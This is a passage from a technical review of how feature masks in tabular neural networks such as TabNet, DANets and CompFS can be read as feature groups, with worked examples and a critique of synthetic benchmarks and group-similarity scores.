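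Arık and Pfister state that γ = 1 restricts each feature to one step, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. In the example, height would keep a prior of 0.4 and could be selected again. Even a feature that took the whole weight of the first mask can be selected again. Its prior of 0 makes its score 0, and if all the other scores are −1 or lower, sparsemax gives it the whole weight again. Negative scores are common because batch normalisation centres the scores before the prior multiplies them. A prior above 1 therefore favours an unused feature only if its score is positive, and lowers the score further if it is negative.

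With γ = 1.5, a feature unused in the first four steps has a prior of about 5.1 at the fifth. Large priors spread the scores apart, so later masks tend to be sparser than earlier ones unless training compensates. A difference in sparsity between steps may therefore come from the prior rather than the data.

TabNet also adds a penalty to its loss, the average entropy of the masks over all rows and steps:

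−Σⱼ Mⱼ log(Mⱼ + ε), with a tiny ε that avoids the logarithm of zero.

The mask (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) has an entropy of 0.67, compared with 1.39 for four equal weights and 0 for a single feature. The penalty applies to each mask separately. If all five steps select only height, the penalty is zero, so only the prior discourages the steps from repeating one another.

### What the first mask has seen

The formula for the first mask requires a[0], but no earlier step produces it and Arık and Pfister's equations leave it undefined, so an implementation has to define it. *Source code for torch_frame.nn.models.tabnet*, from PyTorch Frame, a third-party library for tabular networks, passes the entire row through an extra feature transformer without any mask. It discards the half of the output that would contribute to the prediction and uses the other half as a[0]. The first mask therefore depends on every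 feature in the table, and so do the later masks, through the prior and the chain of steps.

A feature with a mask entry of zero can still affect the output by changing the weights of other features. Arık and Pfister write that such a feature should contribute nothing to the decision, but this is true only of its contribution through the masked row. Suppose that a step outputs the masked capital gain, with a weight of 0.8 for middle-aged people and 0.1 for young people, and gives age a weight of zero for both groups. For capital gains of 0 and 1, the four-point check for additivity gives 0.8 − 0.1 − 0 + 0 = 0.7. Because the result isn't zero, age and capital gain interact in this network, although the mask keeps only capital gain.

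TabNet adds up the outputs of its steps, much as NIT adds up the outputs of its blocks. But in TabNet, features that never share a mask can still interact, because the masks vary with the row.

On Syn4, Arık and Pfister report that TabNet devotes a mask to the switch feature X₁₁ and gives almost no weight to irrelevant features. This is a sensible way to solve the task, since one step can read the switch and later steps can select the features it makes relevant. But treating each mask as a group would put X₁₁ on its own, even though it interacts with all six of the other relevant features in the formula. These masks come from a model trained on 10 million rows, rather than the 10,000 used in the accuracy test, because the larger dataset gave sharper masks.

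### Pushing the steps apart

On ordinary datasets, TabNet's masks are often less tidy. Si and colleagues found that they were dense and overlapped heavily, so that a reader could hardly tell which features mattered at which step. Even with only two steps, the masks together covered every feature of a census dataset. InterpreTabNet is their modification of TabNet. (A different paper from 2023 also uses this name, so a reference to InterpreTabNet needs its authors or year.)

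InterpreTabNet's first change is to treat the mask weights as probabilities and sample from them. To draw one feature from the weights (0.6, 0.4), it adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each weight and picks the feature with the larger sum. This selects the first feature in 60% of draws and the second in 40%. The Gumbel-softmax distribution then replaces the hard pick with a softmax that has a temperature. The gates in CompFS use the same relaxation to choose between on and off.

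A sample of this kind highlights a single feature per row and step, so each mask is easy to read but contains no group. A group appears only when someone pools many rows. For example, Si and colleagues summarise the first mask on the census data by its main features, columns 1, 5 and 7. The network may have used each column for different people, so the pooled list does not show that it used the three together. Si and colleagues acknowledge that their masks do not capture how features relate to one another, and they ask the language model GPT-4 to suggest the relations.

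The second change is a reward for differences between steps. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two lists of probabilities p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ).

The divergence is zero if the lists are equal, 1.76 for (0.9, 0.1) against (0.1, 0.9), and 5.9 for (0.9, 0.1) against (0.001, 0.999). Si and colleagues describe the reward as separating successive masks, but their formula sums the divergence over all pairs of steps and multiplies the total by a setting r_M. The divergence has no upper limit, so the reward keeps growing even when two masks barely overlap, whereas the overlap penalty in CompFS stops at zero. Using the same feature in two steps tends to lower the reward, even if the feature belongs in both, as a switch feature might.

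Larger values of r_M make the masks sparser and reduce accuracy. To choose a value, Si and colleagues train the network repeatedly and check whether the masks meet readability criteria, such as a minimum number of important features and a range for one feature's share of the importance. Because this procedure partly selects for neat masks, their neatness is weak evidence that the data contain separate groups.

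Averaged over 20 training runs, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | TabNet | InterpreTabNet |
|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 85.55 | 87.42 |
| Forest cover | 94.18 | 94.75 |
| Poker hand | 99.00 | 99.50 |
| Higgs boson | 52.94 | 53.08 |
| Diabetes | 56.91 | 55.37 |
| Customer churn | 76.22 | 72.96 |
| Mushroom | 99.94 | 96.62 |

The Higgs result is little help in judging the masks, because both networks did badly compared with the 72.70% that Si and colleagues' gradient-boosted trees reached and the more than 78% that Arık and Pfister had reported for TabNet. The mushroom result is more informative. Arık and Pfister note that odour alone predicts a mushroom's edibility with more than 98.5% accuracy. When one column carries nearly all the information, it is reasonable for every step to use it, and a reward for choosing different features discourages that.

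Si and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students which of five methods best showed the important features, and 13 chose InterpreTabNet. The survey measures how easy the masks are to read, but easy-to-read masks can still be unfaithful to the network.

### Hard and soft gates

*Soft Gates for Sharp Experts in Tabular Representation Learning* (2026) tested hard gates, which are either open or closed, and softmax gates as ways to make masks sparse. Its Sparse Feature Routing Network gives every feature its own small network, called an expert, and sets the weight of each expert separately for each row. With hard gates, the network was less accurate than a dense baseline. It was most accurate with softmax gates and an entropy penalty, and it then relied on an average of 2.9 "effective" features out of 14.

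The paper attributes this to the dead experts that hard gates produce. An expert behind a closed gate receives no gradient, so one that starts out poorly may never improve enough for the selector to choose it. The exact zeros of sparsemax are less of a problem in a per-row mask than in a shared one. A column that drops out of a shared mask is lost for all rows. If TabNet drops a column for one patient, the column may still have a weight for other patients, whose rows continue to train its scores, so it is stuck only if the network drops it for every row.

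The figure of 2.9 must measure how concentrated the weights are, not the number of features with nonzero weight, since softmax gives all 14 features a positive weight. Different measures of concentration can give different values for the same weights. If three features have weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.25, and the other eleven share the remaining 0.05 equally, the exponential of the entropy gives 3.9 effective features, while one divided by the sum of the squared weights gives 3.2. A low count for each row also wouldn't imply that the model uses only a few features across the whole table, because different rows may depend on different features.

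PyTorch Frame's version of TabNet also uses soft gates. It replaces sparsemax with softmax because, according to a comment in the code, softmax performs better. Its masks therefore have no exact zeros, and anyone who wants feature groups has to choose a cut-off. If the table has any categorical columns, the code by default also represents each column by two numbers with separate mask weights, so the same column can have a large weight on one number and a weight near zero on the other.

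*DOFEN* (2024), which proposes a network modelled on forests of decision trees, argues that networks with sparsemax or entmax achieve only "near-sparse" selection. Both functions can produce exact zeros, but training for accuracy may leave the gaps between scores too small to produce many. It therefore helps to check which function the installed version of TabNet uses, and to count the zeros in its masks, before reading groups from them.

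## Reading groups off a trained mask

Once a trained mask has exact zeros, it is easy to list the columns with nonzero entries and treat them as a group. How much the group reveals about the network depends on the weights after the mask, any other paths from the columns to the output, and how the network combines the results of different masks.

### When a zero means that a feature is unused

A zero in a shared mask stops a feature at that mask, but the feature may reach the output by another route. As a general rule, an output doesn't depend on an input if every chain of weights from that input to the output includes at least one zero. This rule comes from *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method for learning which variables influence which.

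The number of paths multiplies with every layer, so nobody can check them one by one. Lachapelle and colleagues instead remove the signs from the weight matrices and multiply them:

C = |W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾| · … · |W⁽²⁾| · |W⁽¹⁾| · M.

M has the mask on its diagonal, so the mask counts as one more layer. The strength of a path is the product of the absolute values of its weights, and each entry of C is the total strength of all paths from one feature to one output. No path has negative strength, so the total is zero only if every path has a zero weight. A nonzero total doesn't prove that the output depends on the feature. For example, if two hidden units both compute ReLU(x) and the output is their difference, the total strength is 1 + 1 = 2, but the output is always zero.

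For parallel routes, one adds up their matrices. DANets have many such routes because of their shortcuts. If all 55 masks on the raw columns of a DANet-20 give a feature zero weight, the network certainly does not use it. A zero in the first layer alone is weak evidence of this. If each mask independently dropped an irrelevant feature with a probability of 90%, all 55 would drop it only 0.3% of the time. CompFS has no shortcuts, so a feature is unused if its gate is closed in every group. In TabNet, a feature with zero weight at every step can still influence the masks, so the zeros do not prove that it is unused.

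Zeros can also disappear if training continues. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, set some of a network's weights to zero and trained it further. The optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients, and these moved the weights away from zero. The deviation grew from about 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻² without any warning. Di Cecco stopped this by reapplying the zeros after every training step. Compressed DANets carry a similar risk, because compression multiplies the mask into the next layer's weights and then discards it. Nothing then keeps a dropped column at zero during further training.

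### The size of a mask weight

Because compression leaves a DANet's outputs unchanged, only the product of a mask weight and the weight after it matters. Take the mask (0.9, 0.1) and suppose the next layer multiplies the masked features by 1 and 9 and adds them up. The result is

1 · 0.9x₁ + 9 · 0.1x₂ = 0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂.

Two features can have the same influence even when one mask weight is nine times the other, if the next layer is linear and gives the feature with the smaller mask weight nine times as much weight. Arık and Pfister write that TabNet's mask weights would correspond to feature importance if the layers after the mask were linear, but this example shows that linearity isn't enough. The next layer would also have to give every feature a weight of the same size.

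Training can make the sizes of mask values more informative than this, because many networks use weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. In the example, the weights 1 and 9 have a penalty of 1 + 81 = 82. The mask (0.5, 0.5) with weights of 1.8 and 1.8 computes the same function with a penalty of 6.48, so weight decay favours masks that reflect the features' influence. However, Chen and colleagues set the strength of weight decay to only 10⁻⁵. The batch normalisation after the weights also cancels their overall scale, so a DANet can lower the penalty by shrinking all the weights together without rebalancing the mask. It is therefore risky to take similar mask values as a sign that features belong together, as Chen and colleagues do in one test.

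The products are a better guide. In a DANet, each mask feeds two weight matrices, so every feature has two columns of products, whose lengths can be compared between features. This requires features on a common scale, because a height recorded in metres instead of centimetres needs a weight 100 times larger for the same effect.

### Features that share a mask

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) proves that features can interact in an ordinary feedforward network only if they all reach some common hidden unit. Otherwise their effects are combined only in the final sum, which creates no interaction. Masks make this rule useful by cutting connections. Without them, nearly all weights are nonzero and every feature reaches every unit, so the rule excludes no interactions.

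The converse holds only "in most cases", according to Tsang and colleagues. Suppose a mask keeps a and b, and two hidden units compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b). Each unit is non-additive, because the four-point check with values of −1 and 1 gives 2 for both. But if the output subtracts the second unit from the first, the result is a + b, so the two features don't interact in the output even though they share a mask and both hidden units.

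A mask can also group features that contribute additively, without interacting. mlverse's *Interpretation tools*, part of the documentation for an R version of TabNet, generates ten random columns and labels each row by whether the sum of columns 3 to 6 is positive. After training, two of the network's three steps focused on these four columns. The masks identified the relevant columns correctly, but the columns do not interact in the score behind the label, because that score is just their sum.

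To rank possible interactions, Tsang and colleagues score each one by multiplying an average of its features' weights into a hidden unit by the total strength of the paths from that unit to the output. The average must be zero when one of the weights is zero. The geometric mean and the minimum meet this requirement, but the arithmetic mean doesn't, since it gives 0.45 for weights of 0.9 and 0. Because the score includes the outgoing paths, it stays the same if we multiply all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, which doesn't change the function the network computes. For a masked network, the score should use each incoming weight multiplied by its mask value.

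Even an interaction that the network does compute may not be needed to predict the target. Di Cecco trained networks on Californian house prices with a penalty on interactions. A weak penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction, while the test error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Tsang and colleagues point out that a network can create spurious interactions while fitting the separate effects of features. They therefore give each feature its own small network, which can fit that feature's separate effect in place of the main network.

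### Features in separate masks

CompFS gives separate groups a clearer meaning. Imrie and colleagues define a valid model as

f(x) = ρ(Σᵢ fᵢ(x_Gᵢ)),

where fᵢ depends only on the features in group Gᵢ and ρ is a final transformation. As in NIT, two features that have no group in common cannot interact in the sum, even if their groups overlap: with the groups {a, b} and {b, c}, a and c don't interact. Other methods define groups differently. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Generalized Gloves of Neural Additive Models*, use groups without overlap and would put all three features in one group, because a and c are connected through b.

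The separation also depends on what ρ can compute. The first layer of a DANet sums the results of its masks too, so a DANet without shortcuts fits the same formula if ρ stands for all the later layers. But the sum is a vector, and a flexible ρ can use its entries to combine the groups in any way. If f₁ = (a, 0) and f₂ = (0, b), the sum is (a, b), and ρ can compute a · b. The general formula therefore excludes no interactions. The groups in CompFS stay separate because the network sums linear functions of the encoders' outputs and then applies only a fixed transformation such as softmax.

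Even the smallest DANets do not guarantee that features selected by different masks stay separate. In the synthetic test in which one mask selected v₆ and v₇ and the other v₅ and v₈, the network had a single block, with one mask on the main path and the other in the shortcut. The network adds the outputs of the two paths and passes the sum to three fully connected layers with ReLU. These layers can combine all four features, even though the target formula keeps the two pairs separate.

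NIT provides the guarantee by keeping its blocks separate until the final sum. Di Cecco does the same for single features by masking the weights in every layer so that each hidden unit depends on only one feature.

### Groups that add up on one scale but not another

Even with a fixed ρ, the groups' contributions add up only before ρ is applied. For example, a classifier's log-odds might start at −4 and rise by 2 for each of two conditions, each of which depends on a different group. The probability is then 1.8% if neither condition holds, 11.9% if one does and 50% if both do. The first condition raises the probability by 10 percentage points when the second is absent and by 38 when it is present, so the groups interact in the probability. With three or more classes and softmax, the contributions add up in the log of the ratio between two classes' probabilities, but not in the probability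 of a single class.

Statisticians call an interaction removable if a transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) describes a study of lung cancer in which smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos exposure alone by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. The combined figure would be 30.9 if the extra risks added up and 221.3 if the risks multiplied. The data were compatible with addition but not with multiplication. For small risks, adding log-odds is nearly the same as multiplying risks. A network like CompFS would therefore need smoking and asbestos in one group to fit these figures, whereas a model that adds probabilities could put them in separate groups.

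Biological knowledge rarely settles which scale is right, as Berrington de González and Cox note, but the purpose of a study sometimes does. The study aimed to find out whether people exposed to asbestos need special help to stop smoking. That depends on how many cancer cases the help would prevent, so the probability scale is the natural choice. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) finds an interaction in a well-known example of biological interaction when it models probabilities, but not when it models their logarithm or the log-odds. It warns that the negative results do not show that biological interaction is absent.

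The same problem arises in regression. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 rows with y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + noise). A regression on y finds a significant interaction between x₁ and x₂, but a regression on log(y) does not. If CompFS works as intended and has no final transformation, it should put x₁ and x₂ in one group when trained on y and in two groups when trained on log(y).

Some interactions remain on every scale that preserves the order of risks. Berrington de González and Cox report that women of normal weight who had used a certain hormone therapy had 1.54 times the usual risk of endometrial cancer, while for obese women the figure was 0.67. No such scale can make both effects point in the same direction. When the effect of one feature reverses with the value of another, the two features have to share a group whichever of these scales the model uses.

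### Tracing groups through layers

One can trace groups through a network by recording which features reach each hidden unit, starting from the first layer. For example, one unit might receive height and weight, and another the liver and kidney readings. A second-layer mask that keeps only the first unit then has the raw columns height and weight as its group, while one that keeps both units has all four features. Multiplying the matrices for C only up to a given layer gives the same sets for that layer. Two features can interact only if some unit before the final sum has both in its set.

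This procedure reveals little about a DANet. Every output of the first layer combines all K groups, so unless some trained weights are exactly zero, all the outputs trace back to the same set of columns, those that at least one mask keeps. Tracing can therefore identify columns that the whole network ignores, but it cannot recover separate groups.

In networks without masks, hardly any weights are exactly zero, so tracing connections requires a threshold. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, keep only the connections whose weights exceed the threshold and then lower it gradually. In their example, y = x₁^x₂ + x₃x₄/1000, x₁ and x₂ connect to the output first, then x₃ joins them, and then x₄. They measure a group's strength by how far the threshold falls from when the group connects to the output to when another feature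 joins the group.

Looking only at the output would miss the group {x₃, x₄}, because x₃ joins x₁ and x₂ before x₄ appears. Liu and colleagues therefore also collect groups at the hidden units. They prove that small weight changes do not disrupt their measure, but rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can, because it changes which connections pass the threshold.

### From gate probabilities to groups

CompFS mostly avoids the problem with sizes because its final masks contain only zeros and ones, but its groups depend on the cut-off for the selection probabilities. Imrie and colleagues keep features with a probability above 0.7, then discard empty and repeated groups.

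The cut-off can change the number of groups as well as their members. Suppose two groups select height and weight with probabilities above 0.85, but the liver reading has a probability of 0.72 in one group and 0.66 in the other. The results are:

| Cut-off | Groups after removing repeats |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | {height, weight, liver} |
| 0.7 | {height, weight, liver} and {height, weight} |
| 0.8 | {height, weight} |

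The overlap penalty in CompFS discourages similar groups but doesn't forbid them. It is therefore worth listing the mask probabilities, repeating the analysis with several cut-offs, and measuring accuracy with the final mask of zeros and ones.

Training raises a feature's selection probability as long as the feature reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalties. A weak but reliable feature can therefore end up with a probability close to 1, just like a strong one. Imrie and colleagues describe the probability as indicating a feature's importance, but it doesn't measure the size of the feature's effect.

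Lachapelle and colleagues apply their cut-off during training. When the total strength of the paths from an input falls below 10⁻⁴, they permanently set its mask entry to zero, and the remaining weights can adapt to its removal. Because this cut-off applies to whole paths, it takes the weights after the mask into account. A cut-off on the mask weights of a DANet would ignore those later weights, so it could remove a feature with a mask weight of 0.01 even if the next layer multiplies that feature by 90.

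### TabNet's aggregated importance

To combine TabNet's masks for a row, Arık and Pfister weight each step by the size of its output. If d[i] is the list of numbers that step i contributes to the prediction, the weight of the step is

η[i] = Σ_c max(d_c[i], 0),

and the importance of feature j for the row is

Σᵢ η[i] · Mⱼ[i] / Σⱼ Σᵢ η[i] · Mⱼ[i].

The denominator makes the importances add up to 1. For example, if two steps have the masks (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0.35, 0, 0.65, 0) over height, weight, liver and kidney, with step weights of 1 and 3, the weighted sum is (1.65, 0.4, 1.95, 0) and the importances are about (0.41, 0.10, 0.49, 0). The liver reading ranks highest because the second step has the larger output.

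However, the formula ignores the last layer, which can enlarge, reverse or cancel parts of the steps' combined output. If the second step's output is a single 3 in a position where the last layer has zero weight, that step contributes nothing to the prediction, but the formula still assigns it three quarters of the importance. This flaw is easy to fix because the last layer is linear, so one can apply it to each step's output separately and use the size of the result as the step's weight.

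A harder problem is that an output of zero can be informative. Suppose a step outputs 5 for patients with a high liver reading and 0 for everyone else. A patient with a low reading gets a lower prediction because of that reading, but the step's weight is zero, so the formula gives the reading no credit. If all steps output zero, the formula divides zero by zero. Each step also passes information to the next, which can affect the prediction indirectly, and the step weights leave this out. Even with perfect step weights, the formula would split each step's credit among its features according to their mask weights.

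*Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (2023) instead adds up the masks over all steps and rows without weighting the steps. In the example, this gives (0.475, 0.2, 0.325, 0) after rescaling, and height ranks first. The plain sum avoids division by zero, but it counts a step that contributes nothing as much as any other. In the mlverse test with four relevant columns, the first step's mask captured a lot of noise, but the aggregated importance was concentrated on the right columns. The noisy step probably had a small output, in which case weighting the steps reduced its influence and a plain sum would not have.

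Neither version produces groups, because adding up the masks discards the information about which features shared a mask. In another mlverse test, column 10 determines whether columns 1 and 2 or columns 5 and 6 affect the label. A plot of the aggregated importance for every row shows this clearly, but only because the rows are sorted by column 10, which the person who made the plot knew was the switch. An average over all rows would show five important columns, but not that the two pairs matter for different rows.

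## Scoring masks on synthetic data with known groups

On a real table nobody knows the true groups, so nobody can say whether a group read off a mask is right. Researchers therefore generate tables from target formulas of their own and check whether the masks recover the groups that they planted there. A complete test has six steps:

1. Draw the features at random, with more columns than the target needs.
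2. Write a formula that combines features within each group and adds up the groups. The four-point check can confirm that features interact within groups and not between them.
3. Train the network and measure its accuracy on new rows, since the masks of a network that hasn't learned the target say little about it.
4. Extract the groups by a rule chosen in advance, including any cut-off.
5. Score the groups against the planted ones, and give the same score to a baseline that cannot group features.
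6. Repeat everything with new random numbers and report the spread.

Few published tests include all six, and the missing steps limit what one can conclude from them.

### The DANets test

Chen and colleagues generated 7,000 rows with 11 features, v₀ to v₁₀, from a Gaussian distribution without correlation. They mention three datasets but list four formulas for the target y:

1. The first formula depends only on v₂, v₃, v₄ and v₅.
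2. The second adds a logarithmic term in v₀ and v₂ to cos(v₅ + sin v₆) and subtracts 10⁻⁸ · v₁₀.
3. The third adds up −10 sin(s/10) + s² for two pairs of features, where s is v₆ + v₇ for one pair and v₅ + v₈ for the other.
4. The fourth equals the first formula if v₁ is negative and the second if v₁ is positive.

Chen and colleagues used each y as a regression target and also split it at the median to make two classes. They trained a DANet-2 with one mask per layer, so only two masks act on the raw columns, one in the main path and one in the shortcut. After training, they drew these two masks as heatmaps and compared them with the formulas by eye.

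The masks found the relevant features. For the first formula, the high values fell on v₂ to v₅, and for the fourth, the masks covered the switch feature v₁ and the features of both branches. For the second, they left out v₁₀, which contributes a term of only about 10⁻⁸ to a target that varies by about 1. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but v₁₀ is irrelevant in practice, and rounding at the 32-bit precision common in neural networks often removes the term altogether.

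The third formula provides the best evidence of grouping. Because 10 sin(s/10) is almost equal to s, each pair contributes roughly s² − s. The square contains the product of the two features, so features interact within a pair but not across pairs. The two masks separated the pairs as planted. But there are only three ways to divide four features into two pairs, so masks that paired the relevant features at random would match the formula one time in three. The network also had as many masks on the raw columns as the formula had groups. A DANet-20 has 55 such masks, and the test doesn't show what they would select.

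For the second formula, Chen and colleagues infer the groups from the sizes of the mask values, since v₀ and v₂ had similar values and so did v₅ and v₆. This inference is weak, partly because the next layer can rescale any mask weight. In the third formula, all four features have the same influence on the target, so grouping them by mask value would put them in one group and hide the two pairs. If a mask for the second formula keeps all four features, its support is also a single group of four.

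The test has no score, no baseline and no reported repeats, so readers can't tell whether a second training run would pair v₆ with v₇ again, or how often the masks would form neat pairs with a shuffled target. The inputs are also uncorrelated. That makes the result easier to interpret, since only the target can have brought two features together, but it means the test doesn't cover correlated features, which most real tables have.

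### Pairs that are useless alone

Kachuee and colleagues tested GMLP on a target that depends even more strongly on pairs of features. They generated 6,400 rows with six binary features, A to F, and kept 1,280 for testing. Each hidden variable between the features and the target has a 99% probability of equaling the exclusive-or (XOR) of two features, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The target is very likely to be 1 if at least two of these hidden variables are 1. If A is equally often 0 and 1, knowing B alone reveals nothing about their XOR, so a method that tests features one by one would find nothing.

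A GMLP with four groups of two slots selected the interacting pairs. As in the DANets test, the evidence is a picture of one trained network, and the designers gave the groups the right size. They also varied the size and number of groups. Accuracy fell when either was too small, but larger values fitted the data just as well. A user could therefore tell from accuracy that the groups are too small, but not that they have room for features that don't belong.

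### A score for groups

TPR and FDR ignore how masks divide up the features, so Imrie and colleagues introduced a score called group similarity. It builds on the Jaccard index of two sets, which is the number of elements they share divided by the number of elements in either. For N planted groups G₁, …, G_N and K found groups Ĝ₁, …, Ĝ_K, the score is

group similarity = (1 / max(N, K)) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Gᵢ ∩ Ĝⱼ| / |Gᵢ ∪ Ĝⱼ|.

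The score compares each planted group with its best match among the found groups. Dividing by the larger of N and K lowers the score of a method that gets some groups right only by returning many.

Suppose the planted groups are {1,2} and {3,4}, and the network finds {1,2,3,4}. Each planted group shares two of four features with the found group, so its Jaccard index is 0.5. The sum is 1, and dividing by two gives 0.5. Other answers to the same problem score as follows:

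| Found groups | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4} | (1 + 1) / 2 | 1.00 |
| {1,2,3}, {4} | (2/3 + 1/2) / 2 | 0.58 |
| {1,2} | (1 + 0) / 2 | 0.50 |
| {1,3}, {2,4} | (1/3 + 1/3) / 2 | 0.33 |
| All six pairs | (1 + 1) / 6 | 0.33 |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | (1/2 + 1/2) / 4 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.5 can mean that a network merged both groups or that it found one perfectly and missed the other. Reporting the number of groups and the TPR as well, as Imrie and colleagues do, helps distinguish these cases.

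Their main baseline is an oracle that is given the relevant features and returns them all as one group. This is the best possible result for ordinary feature selection but easy to beat on grouping. There are seven ways to divide the four features above into two groups, and their average score is 0.57, so someone who knew the features and split them at random would beat the oracle on average.

### CompFS on planted groups

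CompFS and a widely used benchmark both have tasks named Syn1, Syn2 and so on. Here, those names refer only to the benchmark, and the tasks of Imrie and colleagues are CompFS tasks 1 to 4. The first three have 500 independent Gaussian features, 20,000 training rows and 200 test rows, and these rules for the label:

- Task 1: the label is 1 if x₁ > 0.55 or x₂ > 0.55, with the groups {1} and {2}.
- Task 2: the label is 1 if x₁x₂ > 0.30 or x₃x₄ > 0.30, with the groups {1,2} and {3,4}.
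- Task 3: the label is 1 if x₁x₂ > 0.30 or x₁x₃ > 0.30, with the overlapping groups {1,2} and {1,3}.

Task 4 repeats the second task with correlated inputs. Three further tasks use real molecules, which Imrie and colleagues describe by 84 binary features, each recording whether a molecule contains a certain chemical fragment. An invented rule decides which molecules "bind":

- Chemistry task 1: ether or no alkyne.
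- Chemistry task 2: (primary amine or no benzene) and no ether.
- Chemistry task 3: (benzene and no carbonyl) or (alkyne and no ether).

Brackets mark the planted groups, and a fragment outside them is its own group. CompFS could use up to five groups. The table shows its average group similarity over ten runs. For comparison, the last column gives the average score over all ways of splitting the relevant features into two separate groups.

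| Task | CompFS | Oracle with one group | Random split into two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompFS task 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CompFS task 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| CompFS task 3 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Chemistry task 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Chemistry task 2 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Chemistry task 3 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The second task gives the most convincing result. CompFS had to find four features among 500 and pair them correctly, and it scored far above both baselines. On average it found 95% of the relevant features, with no false discoveries and an accuracy of 95.5%. The averages and spreads imply that eight runs recovered the groups exactly, one merged the two pairs, and one found only a single pair.

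On the first task, seven of the ten runs recovered the groups exactly, and the other three returned {1,2} as an extra group or a replacement. Two features can form two separate groups in only one way, so a run only has to find the right features and identify them as separate. The random split is already given both pieces of information.

Comparing CompFS with other methods shows how much its results depend on its design. Lasso, a linear method, found none of the relevant features in the second task, because a product of two independent features centred on zero has no linear trend in either. Stochastic Gates (STG), a network with random gates and a single mask, found all four but can't group them. Imrie and colleagues also trained four STG networks together, with another network combining their outputs. This ensemble has several masks but no penalty on overlap. On the first three tasks it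 found the right features but put them all in one group, so having several masks is not enough to produce separate groups.

The CompFS paper also clusters the oracle's features by correlation, with as many clusters as planted groups. On the first chemistry task, this baseline got a perfect score, higher than that of CompFS, although the paper says CompFS consistently scored highest. The paper reports only 0.50 for the same baseline on CompFS task 1, which is hard to explain because that task, like the chemistry task, has two features and two clusters.

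### Why overlapping groups merge

In the third task, CompFS selected all three relevant features and no others, but it averaged only 1.3 groups, and most runs returned the group {1,2,3}. None of the ten runs can have found both planted groups, because a single perfect score would have at least doubled the reported spread of 0.05.

This happens for the same reason as in the earlier example of ab + ac, where the overlap penalty outweighs the reduction in size penalty from smaller groups. With 500 columns and relative weights of β = 4.5 and β_R = 1.2, splitting the group lowers the size penalty by 0.000018 but adds an overlap penalty of 1.2 for the shared x₁, which is more than 60,000 times as large.

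Splitting the group would lower the loss only if β_R were less than four millionths of β, and a penalty that weak would hardly stop the groups from becoming copies of each other. A group of three from CompFS may therefore contain two features that interact only with the third.

### Molecules with invented labels

CompFS found every relevant fragment in all three chemistry tasks and predicted the labels with 100% accuracy in every run. Its groups still varied, with standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.24 in group similarity, so a model can predict perfectly even when its groups are wrong.

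In the third chemistry task, 7.3% of the selected features were false discoveries. One was ester, which is not in the binding rule but contains two fragments that are, a carbonyl and an ether. The score of 0.62 is only 0.05 above that of a random split into two groups, and 0.05 is about the standard error of an average over ten such runs. CompFS had a harder task than the random split because it had to find the features and the number of groups, but the result is little evidence that it can pair the features.

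The second chemistry task has a different problem: its planted groups aren't the only correct ones. Write each fragment as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and consider the score

amine − benzene − 2 · ether.

A molecule binds exactly when this score is above −0.5. Without ether, the score falls to −1 only if the molecule has benzene but no amine, and with ether it never exceeds −1. The three fragments can therefore contribute separately before the threshold is applied. Three groups of one fragment each would satisfy Imrie and colleagues' definition, which asks for as many groups as possible, but group similarity gives this answer only 0.50. Brackets in a logical formula don't prove an interaction. The four-point check, on the scale where the groups add up, would have shown before training that the fragments can contribute separately.

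### The six-function benchmark

Most work on per-row masks uses a benchmark that began with Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, the paper that introduced L2X. They had four datasets with ten features. Later versions, including those for INVASE and TabNet, have six functions and 11 independent features from a standard Gaussian distribution. In the version of Ellinson and colleagues, the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^U), where U is:

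- Syn1: X₁X₂.
- Syn2: X₃² + X₄² + X₅² + X₆² − 4.
- Syn3: −10 sin(0.2X₇) + |X₈| + X₉ + e^(−X₁₀) − 2.4.
- Syn4: the value of Syn1 if X₁₁ < 0, otherwise Syn2.
- Syn5: the value of Syn1 if X₁₁ < 0, otherwise Syn3.
- Syn6: the value of Syn2 if X₁₁ < 0, otherwise Syn3.

The benchmark tests only which features a mask selects, measured by TPR and FDR, so it can't show whether the mask groups them correctly. In Syn2 and Syn3, U is a sum of functions of single features, so none of the four relevant features interact in the log-odds. A mask that keeps all four has a TPR of 100% and an FDR of 0%, but if we read it as one group and compare it with four planted groups of one feature each, its group similarity is only 0.25.

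Published results for Syn3 are also hard to compare because the formula has changed. The sine term is −100 sin(2X) in the L2X paper and −10 sin(2X) in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024). Its standard deviation is about 71 in the L2X version, 7 in the 2024 version and 2 in the version used by Ellinson and colleagues, while no other term has a standard deviation above 2.2 in any version. In the L2X version, one feature practically decides the label, so a method could miss the other three without predicting much worse. The 2024 formula also lacks the exponential that turns U into a valid probability, so anyone repeating the test should check the code.

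### How well the methods recover features

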